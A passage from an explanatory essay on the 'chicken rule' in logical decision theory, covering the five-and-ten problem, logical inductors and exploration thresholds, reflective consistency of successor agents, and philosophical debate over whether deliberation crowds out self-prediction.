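Benson-Tilsen warns that this may fail in a framework that Paul Christiano and others developed in 2013, because there the rule may force only an infinitesimal probability, one above zero but smaller than every positive fraction. The framework came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes it as a way around Alfred Tarski's theorem that an expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. In the framework, the language can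 refer to the probabilities of its own sentences instead.

One would like these probabilities to be exactly right about themselves. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* states this as a condition for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

No P satisfies the condition. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 1". If P(G) is below 1, the condition gives probability 1 to the statement "P(G) < 1". But that statement is G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then "P(G) < 1" has probability 1, and the condition makes P(G) less than 1, which is also a contradiction.

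Christiano and his co-authors therefore keep only the direction from left to right, and prove that some P satisfies it. P(G) is then 1. The statements that P(G) is above 0.999 and above 0.999999 also have probability 1, and so does the false statement that P(G) is below 1. An agent with these probabilities can know each of them to within any margin, but not always exactly.

The direct translation of the rule fails because of this limit. Suppose an agent chooses five only if the rule makes it do so, so that A = five exactly when P(A = five) = 0. If this probability were 0.3, the agent would be certain that the probability was above 0.2, and therefore certain that the rule didn't fire and that it wouldn't take five. The probability would then be 0, not 0.3. The same argument excludes every positive number, so the probability is 0.

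The agent is therefore certain that it won't take five, and hence that the rule doesn't fire. So it is certain that the probability of five is above 0 but below 0.01, 0.0001 and so on. This is Benson-Tilsen's infinitesimal. The actual value is 0, so the agent can't divide by it. If the agent could look up the actual value, it would find 0 and take five every time.

Slepnev's agent avoided the corresponding failure because S is sound. No matching assumption is possible here, because every P in this framework gives probability 1 to some false sentences about itself, such as G. Dividing by the infinitesimal wouldn't help either, because the agent also knows the probability of "A = five and U = 0" only to within an infinitesimal, and the ratio of two infinitesimals can be any number.

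### A threshold above zero

With a threshold, the agent does not need exact knowledge. The rule becomes "take any action whose probability is below ε", where ε is a small positive number such as 0.01.

The agent that takes five only because of the rule now does so exactly when P(A = five) < 0.01. If the probability were 0.005, the agent would be certain that the rule fired, so the probability would be 1, not 0.005. If it were 0.02, the agent would be certain that the rule didn't fire, so the probability would be 0, not 0.02. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.01, which is not below the threshold, so the agent takes ten. It can also divide by 0.01 to get the correct expected utility of 5 for five.

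As Yudkowsky (2013) acknowledges in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the proof that such a P exists doesn't show how to compute P, so it doesn't help anyone build the agent. A computable agent has to improve its probabilities over time, so it is natural to let it face the same choice in many rounds.

Suppose the agent is well calibrated, so that things it considers 1% likely happen about 1% of the time, and has already learned that ten pays more. If it gave taking five a probability of 0.001 in every round, the rule would make it take five every time, and if it gave a probability of 0.2, it would never take five, so both predictions would be badly wrong. A calibrated agent ends up with probabilities very close to 0.01, slightly below in some rounds and slightly above in others, and it takes five about once in a hundred rounds.

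Over 10,000 rounds, the agent gets about 100 fives and 9,900 tens, for a total of about 99,500 instead of 100,000. It loses an average of 0.05 a round. Unlike Slepnev's rule, the threshold rule does fire, and the loss grows with the difference between the actions' payoffs. If the worse action lost a million, the agent would lose about 10,000 a round on average.

### With and without random choices

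Learning programs commonly use random exploration for a similar purpose. In a simple version, the agent takes the action it thinks best in 99% of rounds and the other one in a randomly chosen 1%. If it can't predict which rounds these will be, each action keeps a probability of at least 0.01.

The threshold rule also keeps the probabilities of the two actions from settling near zero, but it doesn't need a source of randomness, so the agent can be completely deterministic. If the agent could tell that the rule wouldn't fire in a certain round, it would give five a probability below 0.01, and the rule would fire. Demski and Garrabrant recommend this as a way to explore, since exploration works only if the agent can't foresee it. An agent that could recognise the rounds in which it was going to explore might treat them as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

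The two methods also differ in when they explore. Random exploration continues whatever the agent does, whereas the threshold rule applies only to actions the agent considers very unlikely. If an agent had good reasons to take five in some rounds and ten in others, and couldn't predict which it would take, the rule might never apply.

### What logical inductors can learn about themselves

The argument about calibration assumed that an agent could have accurate probabilities for its own actions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method, called a logical inductor, that comes close to this in the long run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about programs and about its own probabilities, and revises them day by day as a slow process proves more theorems.

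A logical inductor is defined by comparison with a stock market. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Traders are programs that buy and sell these shares. The prices form a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader that risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits. For example, if shares in a sentence about the agent's action were always too cheap, a trader could make unlimited profits by continuing to buy them.

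Two of their theorems bear on the threshold rule. First, a logical inductor learns to give accurate probabilities to statements about its current probabilities, with a margin of error that shrinks to zero. Second, if each day has a sentence that states "my probability today is below p", the probabilities of these sentences converge to p. If p is 0.8, they end up so close to 0.8 that no fast trader can profit from guessing on which side they will fall.

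Under the threshold rule, "A takes five today" is a sentence of this kind on every day when the agent would otherwise take ten. The probability of five should therefore approach ε once the agent reliably prefers ten. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent will come to prefer ten.

### A trader who bets against the ten

Without exploration, the agent may never come to prefer ten. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) constructs a logical inductor that leads the agent to converge to taking five. He divides utilities by 10 to keep them between 0 and 1, so five yields 0.5 and ten yields 1.

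In his construction, one trader begins with most of the money in the market and uses it for conditional bets, which are cancelled if their condition is false. It bets that taking five yields 0.5 and that taking ten yields 0, and no other trader is rich enough to move the prices much. The agent therefore takes five. The trader's bets on five are correct, and its bets on ten are cancelled because the agent didn't take ten. The trader loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day.

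This is the five-and-ten problem again, with a bet in place of the spurious proof. Garrabrant's remedy is the threshold rule, which he regards as the counterpart of the chicken rule. If the agent keeps taking five, the probability that it takes ten falls until the rule makes it take ten. The bets on ten are then settled, and the trader loses money because ten yields 1. If this happens often enough, the trader runs out of money and the expected utility of ten rises to its correct value.

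Garrabrant states, without giving a proof, that the agent then takes ten except in a set of rounds whose "lower density" is at most ε. This means that the share of fives so far keeps returning to ε or below, or at least arbitrarily close to it, though it could be higher for long stretches in between.

A commenter called William_S asked whether the agent had to actually take the ten, and proposed adding rich traders who would keep the market's probability of every action above ε. Sam Eisenstat replied that the harmful trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten. The bets are cancelled when the agent doesn't take it, even if other traders expect it to.

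Slepnev's original rule works without ever firing, but the probabilistic threshold rule has to fire, because a logical inductor learns from what the agent does. *Musings on Exploration* describes proof-based agents as exploring too, but only in models in which S "proves" that they won't take an action.

Eisenstat also noted that this five-and-ten problem can be solved using proofs. Suppose the inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proved and keeps its probabilities consistent with the simple logical relations between sentences. Then, because "A = ten → U = 1" is easy to prove, ten has an expected utility of 1 whenever its probability is above zero. Eisenstat saw the example as an illustration of Garrabrant's approach, which is meant for problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

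### How rarely the agent can explore

The agent could reduce the losses from exploring by lowering ε from round to round. A reader of *what would i do self prediction in simple algorithms* remarked that, logically, any ε above zero should prevent conditioning on a falsehood. But the agent must also explore often enough to bankrupt a trader who bets against a good action.

*Density zero exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, requires an infinite amount of exploration in total. If the agent explored with probability 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, it would explore only about once on average, however many rounds it played, and a sufficiently rich trader could survive that.

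If the probability in round n is 1/n, the total grows without limit while the share of rounds spent exploring falls to zero. This still isn't enough for the threshold rule. The thresholds in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1. Traders can therefore hold the price of the neglected action just above the threshold in those rounds at a limited total cost. The rule then never fires there, and bets against the action are never settled.

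A more slowly falling threshold has the same weakness, because one can always pick rounds that are further apart. The agent needs to explore infinitely often in every easily described set of rounds. It can do this while the share of exploratory rounds falls to zero, but not by using a steadily shrinking threshold.

### Acting by the rule and acting by choice

Garrabrant thinks the obvious objection is that exploring is risky, since a single bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. But he considers another problem larger. The agent can take an action either because it expects that action to have the best result or because the rule forces it to. It learns about an action it otherwise neglects only when the rule forces it, and the consequences may be different when it chooses the action deliberately.

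His example adds a bonus to the choice between five and ten. Whichever the agent takes, it also receives 100 times the probability that its logical inductor assigned to the agent taking five. (He divides the total by 1,000 to keep it below 1, which doesn't affect the comparison.) This resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent.

Let ε be 0.01 again. An agent that nearly always takes five assigns taking five a probability of about 0.99, so it gets 5 + 99 = 104 in an ordinary round. An agent that nearly always takes ten assigns taking five a probability of about 0.01, so it gets 10 + 1 = 11.

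The agent can't learn this from the rounds in which the rule fires. Suppose it usually takes ten. When the rule makes it take five, the probability of five is still about 0.01, because the agent couldn't foresee that the rule would fire. It gets 5 + 1 = 6 instead of the usual 11. Now suppose it usually takes five. When the rule makes it take ten, it gets 10 + 99 = 109 instead of the usual 104. In both cases, it learns that taking ten is worth 5 more than taking five, so it ends up taking ten and getting 11.

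The agent has correctly learned what happens when it unexpectedly takes the five. The proof-based agent in Troll Bridge has a related fault because it judges crossing the bridge by models in which its own logic has failed.

*Predictable Exploration* considers one reply, which is to explore on a schedule that others can foresee. If everyone knew the agent would take five in every hundredth round, its probability of taking five in those rounds would be close to 1. The agent would get about 105 and learn what taking five is worth when others predict it. But a logical inductor can also foresee the schedule, and would be nearly certain that the agent wouldn't take ten in those rounds, so the expected utility of ten could again be undefined or badly wrong.

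Predictable actions are also a problem in games. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who can foresee that the agent will cooperate may defect, and the agent then learns not to cooperate. *Predictable Exploration* therefore suggests trying out policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. This rewards the other player for cooperating. But some agents based on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot, and a shrewd opponent might hold out for an even more generous policy.

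The post proposes choosing the policy with a logical inductor that has run for only a short time, to keep the agent from foreseeing its own exploration. This early inductor can't predict when it will explore, but one that has run for longer can. In Garrabrant's example, the early inductor would sometimes try the policy "take five". By the time the agent acted, the later inductor would take this into account and give five a high probability, so the early one could learn that the policy yields about 105. The post calls the method "hackish" and leaves open how early an inductor can be used before its choices are too unreliable.

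The method may work better for logical inductors than for proof-based agents. According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, an early inductor can learn to trust a predictor that uses a stronger logic, and can therefore choose a predictable policy. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a proof-based agent would have to stop searching early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor makes no mistakes. The commenter thinks the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that any search length meets both conditions.

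Another commenter describes both the chicken rule and exploration as ways of cutting every link between the agent's action and whatever might predict it. Some of these links are useful, such as a short argument that lets a partner in the prisoner's dilemma foresee the agent's cooperation, while others are worth cutting, as in matching pennies, where one player wins by guessing the other's move. The commenter would have the agent choose predictably which links to keep, but recognizes that it would then need to know what each policy leads to without acting unpredictably. One suggestion was to apply the chicken rule again to the choice of policy, but this would probably recreate similar problems at that level.

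## Is the rule a hack?

Benson-Tilsen argued that playing chicken is the only way for agents like his to win, but he also calls it "not a wholly satisfactory solution". The agent seems to him to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and he isn't sure that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* calls the rule a hack because the rule avoids one contradiction without explaining what it means to suppose that an agent does something it doesn't do.

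### What the agent gives up

A sound S can't prove which action A takes, or any other fact that would rule out one of the actions. It can still prove many other things about A, for example that A's copies act alike.

The rule removes no theorems from S, so it doesn't destroy knowledge the agent had, as "sabotage" suggests. It is part of A's program, and S can prove less about this program's output than about that of some others. The agent in the nine-line proof had the self-knowledge that A lacks, since S could prove that it would take the five.

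The loss need not affect everything the agent does. If S is PA, ZFC can prove that A takes the ten. The program could therefore include a second part that searches for ZFC proofs about A and uses them to plan how to spend the ten dollars, as long as its results never influence the choice. An agent with the finite rule loses even less, because S can prove what it does and the agent only has to avoid finding the proof too early. The main practical drawback is that predictors limited to S can't foresee the choice either.

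In 2012, a commenter on LessWrong argued that a well-behaved agent shouldn't have to give up proofs of its own action. The commenter thought the danger was inconsistency. An agent might prove that it will take one box, derive the silly conditional that if it takes both it will get a fortune, and then take both, which would make its first proof wrong. Nesov replied that this can't happen if S is sound. If S proves that the agent takes one box, the agent does take one box, so S must also prove something that leads the agent to do so, such as that taking both boxes would cost it 300 dollars. The agent then chooses for a bad reason, even though its beliefs are true.

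Nesov also said that knowing one's action is harmless in itself. The harm comes from using this knowledge to decide, because the agent then no longer chooses an action for its effects.

The commenter proposed an agent that doesn't use conditionals. It finds every program U runs that provably has the same output as A, and replaces them all with a blank. It then calculates what U would return with each action in the blank. In the five-and-ten problem, this agent takes the ten even if it already knows that it will, because it never has to assume something false about itself.

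However, this agent can also go wrong because of Löb's theorem. Suppose U also runs a program B that always outputs five. U pays 5 for five and 10 for ten as usual, except that it would pay nothing if B output ten. If S proves that A and B have the same output, the agent puts the same action in both blanks. It calculates 5 for five and 0 for ten, and takes five, so A and B do have the same output. By Löb's theorem, S proves that they do, and the agent gets 5. The chicken rule would prevent this. Since B always outputs five, if S proved that A and B have the same output, it would also prove that A doesn't take ten, and the rule would make A take ten.

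Someone in the discussion had earlier tried a more general version, in which the agent looks for any function f such that S proves U = f(A). In Newcomb's problem, that agent may first find the function that always gives 1,000. The agent then sees no advantage in taking one box, so it takes both and gets 1,000, which is the value the function gives.

Modal UDT supports part of the commenter's claim. S can sometimes prove which action modal UDT takes, but only if that action leads to the best possible outcome. Benson-Tilsen calls his results "some small evidence" that crippling one's self-knowledge may be unavoidable for logically omniscient agents, which know everything that follows from their beliefs. He sees this as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty, which would cover agents that haven't yet worked out all the consequences of what they know.

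### Whether the agent would delete the rule

An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not change how it makes decisions when given the chance. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether a UDT agent with the chicken rule meets this condition.

The chicken step keeps an agent that asks its questions in an unlucky order from taking the five, even though the step never fires if S is sound. A programmer who knows that S is sound would therefore keep the rule rather than delete it to save time. But an agent deciding whether its successor should have the rule has to use S, which can't prove that a successor with the rule will take the ten.

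Suppose a parent agent with the rule can either keep the rule in its successor's program or delete it, and the successor will then face the five-and-ten problem. Without the rule, the successor would ask its questions in the unlucky order and take the five, but deleting the rule saves computing time worth 1. Deleting therefore yields 6, and keeping yields 10. S can prove that deleting yields 6, because the nine-line proof applies to a successor without the rule.

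To establish the value of keeping the rule, S only has to prove that the successor takes the ten if the parent keeps the rule. Whether it can depends on the orders in which the parent and successor check their actions. As in the games between two agents, S can prove that if the rule fires for the parent's first or second action, it also fires for the action in the same position in the successor's order.

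Let the parent check "keep" first and the successor check "ten" first. There are three cases:

- The rule fires for the first action. The parent keeps the rule and the successor takes ten.
- The rule fires for the second action. The parent deletes the rule.
- The rule doesn't fire. A successor with the rule finds the correct values and takes ten.

Whenever the parent keeps the rule, the successor takes ten. S proves this, so the parent finds a value of 10 for keeping the rule and 6 for deleting it, and therefore keeps the rule.

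Now let the successor check "five" first, and let V be the sentence "if the parent keeps the rule, the utility is 5". Suppose S proves V:

- If the rule fires for the first action, the parent keeps the rule and the successor takes five, so the utility is 5.
- If the rule fires for the second action, the parent deletes the rule.
- If the rule doesn't fire, the parent finds 5 for keeping and 6 for deleting, so it deletes the rule.

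V is true in every case, so S proves V by Löb's theorem. The parent deletes the rule and gets 6 when it could have had 10. If the parent checks "delete" first, the two results swap.

So whether this agent keeps the rule depends on the order of the actions, which has nothing to do with the rule's merits. A designer can't rely on choosing the right order, because a successor may face many problems, and the best action may come first in one and second in another.

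A parent with a stronger proof system does better. If the successor uses PA and the parent uses PA plus the axiom "PA + Con(PA) is consistent", the parent can prove that a successor with the rule takes the ten. It then keeps the rule whatever the order. But in a long line of successors, each would need a weaker system than the one before. An agent with a limited search has a similar problem with proof length. S can prove what the successor does by tracing its run, but the trace is longer than any proof the successor searches, so a parent that relies on it has to search further than its successor.

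Modal UDT's rule is implicit in the order in which it considers outcomes, so there is no separate clause to delete. To lose the rule, it would have to change that order. The example with the parent doesn't show whether it would make that change, or what an agent would do if it could rewrite its whole program.

### What the rule leaves undefined

*two issues with playing chicken with the universe* objects that the rule doesn't tell us how to construct a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. The paper's two examples, the agent that pictures a number and the perfect predictor, don't defeat an agent with an oracle, but this objection doesn't depend on them.

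Nesov at first hoped that the rule showed what would follow from each action. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he pointed out that under the rule, for every action a, adding the axiom "A = a" to S gives a consistent theory of that action's consequences. One could start from any theory that is true of the actual world and obtain a description of each alternative. He thought this seemed to solve a long-standing problem.

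He soon found the construction less interesting. One can get consistent theories of this kind by replacing A with an agent whose action S can't determine, even though a stronger system proves that the two agents act alike. For example, let A be a program that always takes ten. S proves that it doesn't take five. Replace it with an agent that uses the oracle to check whether S is inconsistent, and takes five if it is and ten if it isn't. If S is sound, this agent also always takes ten, but S can't prove that. Adding the axiom "the agent takes five" to S therefore gives a consistent theory, which proves that the utility would be 5. This is the right counterfactual, even though the agent doesn't deliberate at all.

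To make such a replacement, we have to find every copy of the agent. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem we replace a player who always takes one box but overlook the copy that the predictor runs. S then proves that the second box is full whatever the player does, and that taking both boxes would pay 1,001,000 dollars. Nesov argued that anyone who can find all the copies has already solved the hard part of the problem.

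The chicken rule doesn't require anyone to look for copies of A, because the rule is part of A's program and every exact copy has it too. Nesov suggested that an agent might in this way make itself incomprehensible to S from the inside. He didn't know whether someone outside could do the same to an agent they couldn't alter.

Even with the rule, the theory for an action may describe the wrong consequences. In Fallenstein's modified five-and-ten problem, S proves that the risky action yields nothing, because the agent takes it only in models where the rule has fired.

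A reader of Slepnev's post sketched what a fuller account might look like. People who consider what would have happened if Gore had won the US election in 2000 give up the belief that Bush won Florida, but not the belief that 271 is more than 266. The reader suggested giving the agent an ordered list of what it knows, with the axioms of S first, then the universe apart from A, and A's source code last. The agent would start by supposing "A = a", then add one item at a time, leaving out any it finds to contradict what it has so far. An agent that supposed it took the ten would then give up some of its beliefs about its own code and keep its beliefs about the payoffs.

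This proposal would do much of what the chicken rule does, since a proof of "A ≠ ten" needs A's code. It also specifies which facts to keep, which the rule doesn't. But someone replied that nobody knows how to separate A from the rest of U, and the reader admitted that choosing the order of the list is difficult. The third charge is therefore fair, because the rule ensures that each supposition is consistent, but a theory of counterfactuals would also have to specify what follows from each one.

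### Deliberating and predicting

One could defend the rule as a consequence of the nature of choice. Perhaps nobody can deliberate about an action while already knowing whether they will do it. Philosophers have long disagreed about this, but they don't discuss the chicken rule, so their arguments apply to it only by analogy.

Isaac Levi, the best-known defender of this view, gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007), he distinguishes two theses. The weak thesis is that people who are choosing should regard each of their options as a serious possibility, meaning that it is compatible with everything they fully believe. The strong thesis is that they should not assign any probabilities to their options.

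Levi's argument for the strong thesis uses bets. Suppose someone can take five dollars or ten and prefers the ten. We offer her a ticket that pays one dollar if she takes the ten. She can buy it and then take the ten, so she gains at any price below a dollar. If her probabilities are the rates at which she would bet, she must be certain that she will take the ten. By the weak thesis, the five is then no longer an option for her. The same happens whenever someone prefers one option to another, so principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi thinks probabilities for one's own options are useless for deliberation, but he doesn't claim that assigning them is incoherent.

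The weak thesis closely matches what the chicken rule guarantees. If we treat the theorems of S as the agent's full beliefs, the thesis requires that S remain consistent when we add "A = a", for every action a. The rule ensures this if S is sound. But the thesis doesn't require any particular way of keeping the options open. A person might set aside a prediction about their own action, whereas the chicken rule makes the agent act against it.

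Levi's theses give less support to the probabilistic version of the rule. His weak thesis allows an option to have probability 0 and still be a serious possibility, but an agent that divides by that probability needs it to be above 0. His strong thesis would rule out the agent's using probabilities for its own options at all.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), rejects the strong thesis. One of his objections, which Levi quotes, is that someone who has any doubt that she will take the ten may be willing to buy the ticket and take the ten, but not to buy the ticket on its own. Levi answers that if she is really choosing, she controls both the purchase and the action, so there is no room for this doubt.

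Rabinowicz also considers someone who had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today. If the strong thesis is true, she must give up her estimate when she begins deliberating, though she still has the evidence. He suggests that a defender of the thesis could divide the mind into two parts, one that makes predictions and one that chooses, and withhold certain predictions from the part that chooses. An agent that chooses using PA and plans using ZFC would have this structure, and the part that chooses would never have to give up a prediction because PA couldn't prove one.

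Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, argues that any plausible account of human agency has to allow people beliefs about their own acts while they deliberate, but that these beliefs play no part in justifying what they do. In a passage that *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes, he calls it a fallacy to conclude that one should do something because one is likely, or unlikely, to do it. He sees no need to ban probabilities for one's own acts, because an act's expected utility depends on what would happen if one did it, not on how likely one is to do it.

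Read literally, the chicken rule is an example of Joyce's fallacy, since it requires the agent to take an action because the agent has proved that it won't. A defender can reply that if S is sound, Slepnev's agent never takes an action for this reason. But the threshold rule for logical inductors does fire, and the agent then takes an action only because it considered the action unlikely. The defender has to justify taking that action by what the agent learns.

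Joyce's argument assumes that an agent's beliefs about which action it will take don't affect each action's apparent value. This assumption fails for proof-based agents, because once S proves "A ≠ ten", it also proves every statement of the form "if A = ten, then the utility is u". The chicken rule partly restores the independence that Joyce assumes.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects Levi's argument at several points. He denies that a betting rate always measures a belief. For example, he is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he might lie awake worrying. He also thinks that someone can be certain of choosing rationally before knowing which option is rational, and that the purpose of deliberation is to work this out. If Levi replied that an ideally rational agent sees the answer at once, Hájek would say that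 such an agent doesn't deliberate.

Hájek also points out that being certain you won't do something doesn't make you unable to do it. A diner who is certain she will order the red wine can still order the white. If this is right, an agent could in principle know that it won't take the ten and still compare it properly with the five, provided it had a way to evaluate an action it is certain not to take. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division, so they can exist even when the condition has probability 0. But this leaves open what those conditional probabilities should be, and the chicken rule's critics ask the same question about counterfactuals.

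The dispute isn't settled. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of Levi's view and the best argument for it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses an example in which neuroscientists control your thoughts through an implant and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. The example is meant to bring out the difference between predicting that you will go, which rests on evidence, and deciding to go, which rests on reasons for acting. This distinction doesn't by itself support the chicken rule, because one can accept it without accepting that a prediction prevents a decision.

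### Machines that defy a prediction

The idea of a machine that acts against predictions of its own behaviour is also much older than the rule. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács traces it to work by Karl Popper in 1950 and Michael Scriven in 1965, and illustrates it with a device that has a red bulb and a blue one. A superintelligent predictor knows all the laws of physics and exactly how the device works. At 11:59 the predictor must press a red or a blue button to announce which bulb will light at noon. A simple circuit called the "Negator" detects the choice and lights the other bulb, so the prediction is always wrong, even in a completely deterministic world.

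Takács describes two explanations of this paradox of predictability. Rummens and Cuypers (2010) think it arises only if the predictor is in the same universe as the device, and the device learns the prediction and then acts against it. A predictor outside the universe could be right because it wouldn't have to reveal its prediction. Gijsbers (2023) derives the paradox from the halting problem, and so considers its source logical, not physical. Takács favours Gijsbers's explanation and objects that Rummens and Cuypers overlook the case in which the predictor and the device are the same.

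The agent with the chicken rule is such a case. It consults the oracle about what S proves, and if S proved that it won't take some action, it would take that action. No contradiction follows, because a sound S doesn't prove which action the agent will take. We can predict the agent correctly in ZFC without placing anything outside the universe, because the agent never consults the oracle about what ZFC proves about it.

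Takács draws the stronger conclusion that even a deterministic agent can't predict its own future states. This may hold for predicting everything the agent will do, but it is too strong for single actions. A program can print "I will output ten" and then output ten. The paradox arises only if the agent would act against the prediction.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a person like this, Bob, who does whatever a prediction machine considers unlikely and refuses to do whatever it considers likely. The post accepts that nobody can always predict what someone like Bob will do once he has seen the prediction. It also rejects Joyce's claim that Bob must be reasoning badly, because he may enjoy proving predictions wrong. This defense doesn't apply to Slepnev's agent in Newcomb's problem or in five-and-ten, where the agent gains nothing by defying a prediction.

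The paradox shows that the chicken rule doesn't require anything mysterious, because a deterministic machine can make it impossible for a predictor it consults to be right. But the Negator doesn't try to choose the better bulb, so its behavior isn't evidence about whether a good decision-maker should defy predictions. The case for defying them rests on two arguments, from Löb's theorem and from Benson-Tilsen's corollary, about agents that compare their actions by proving conditionals about themselves.
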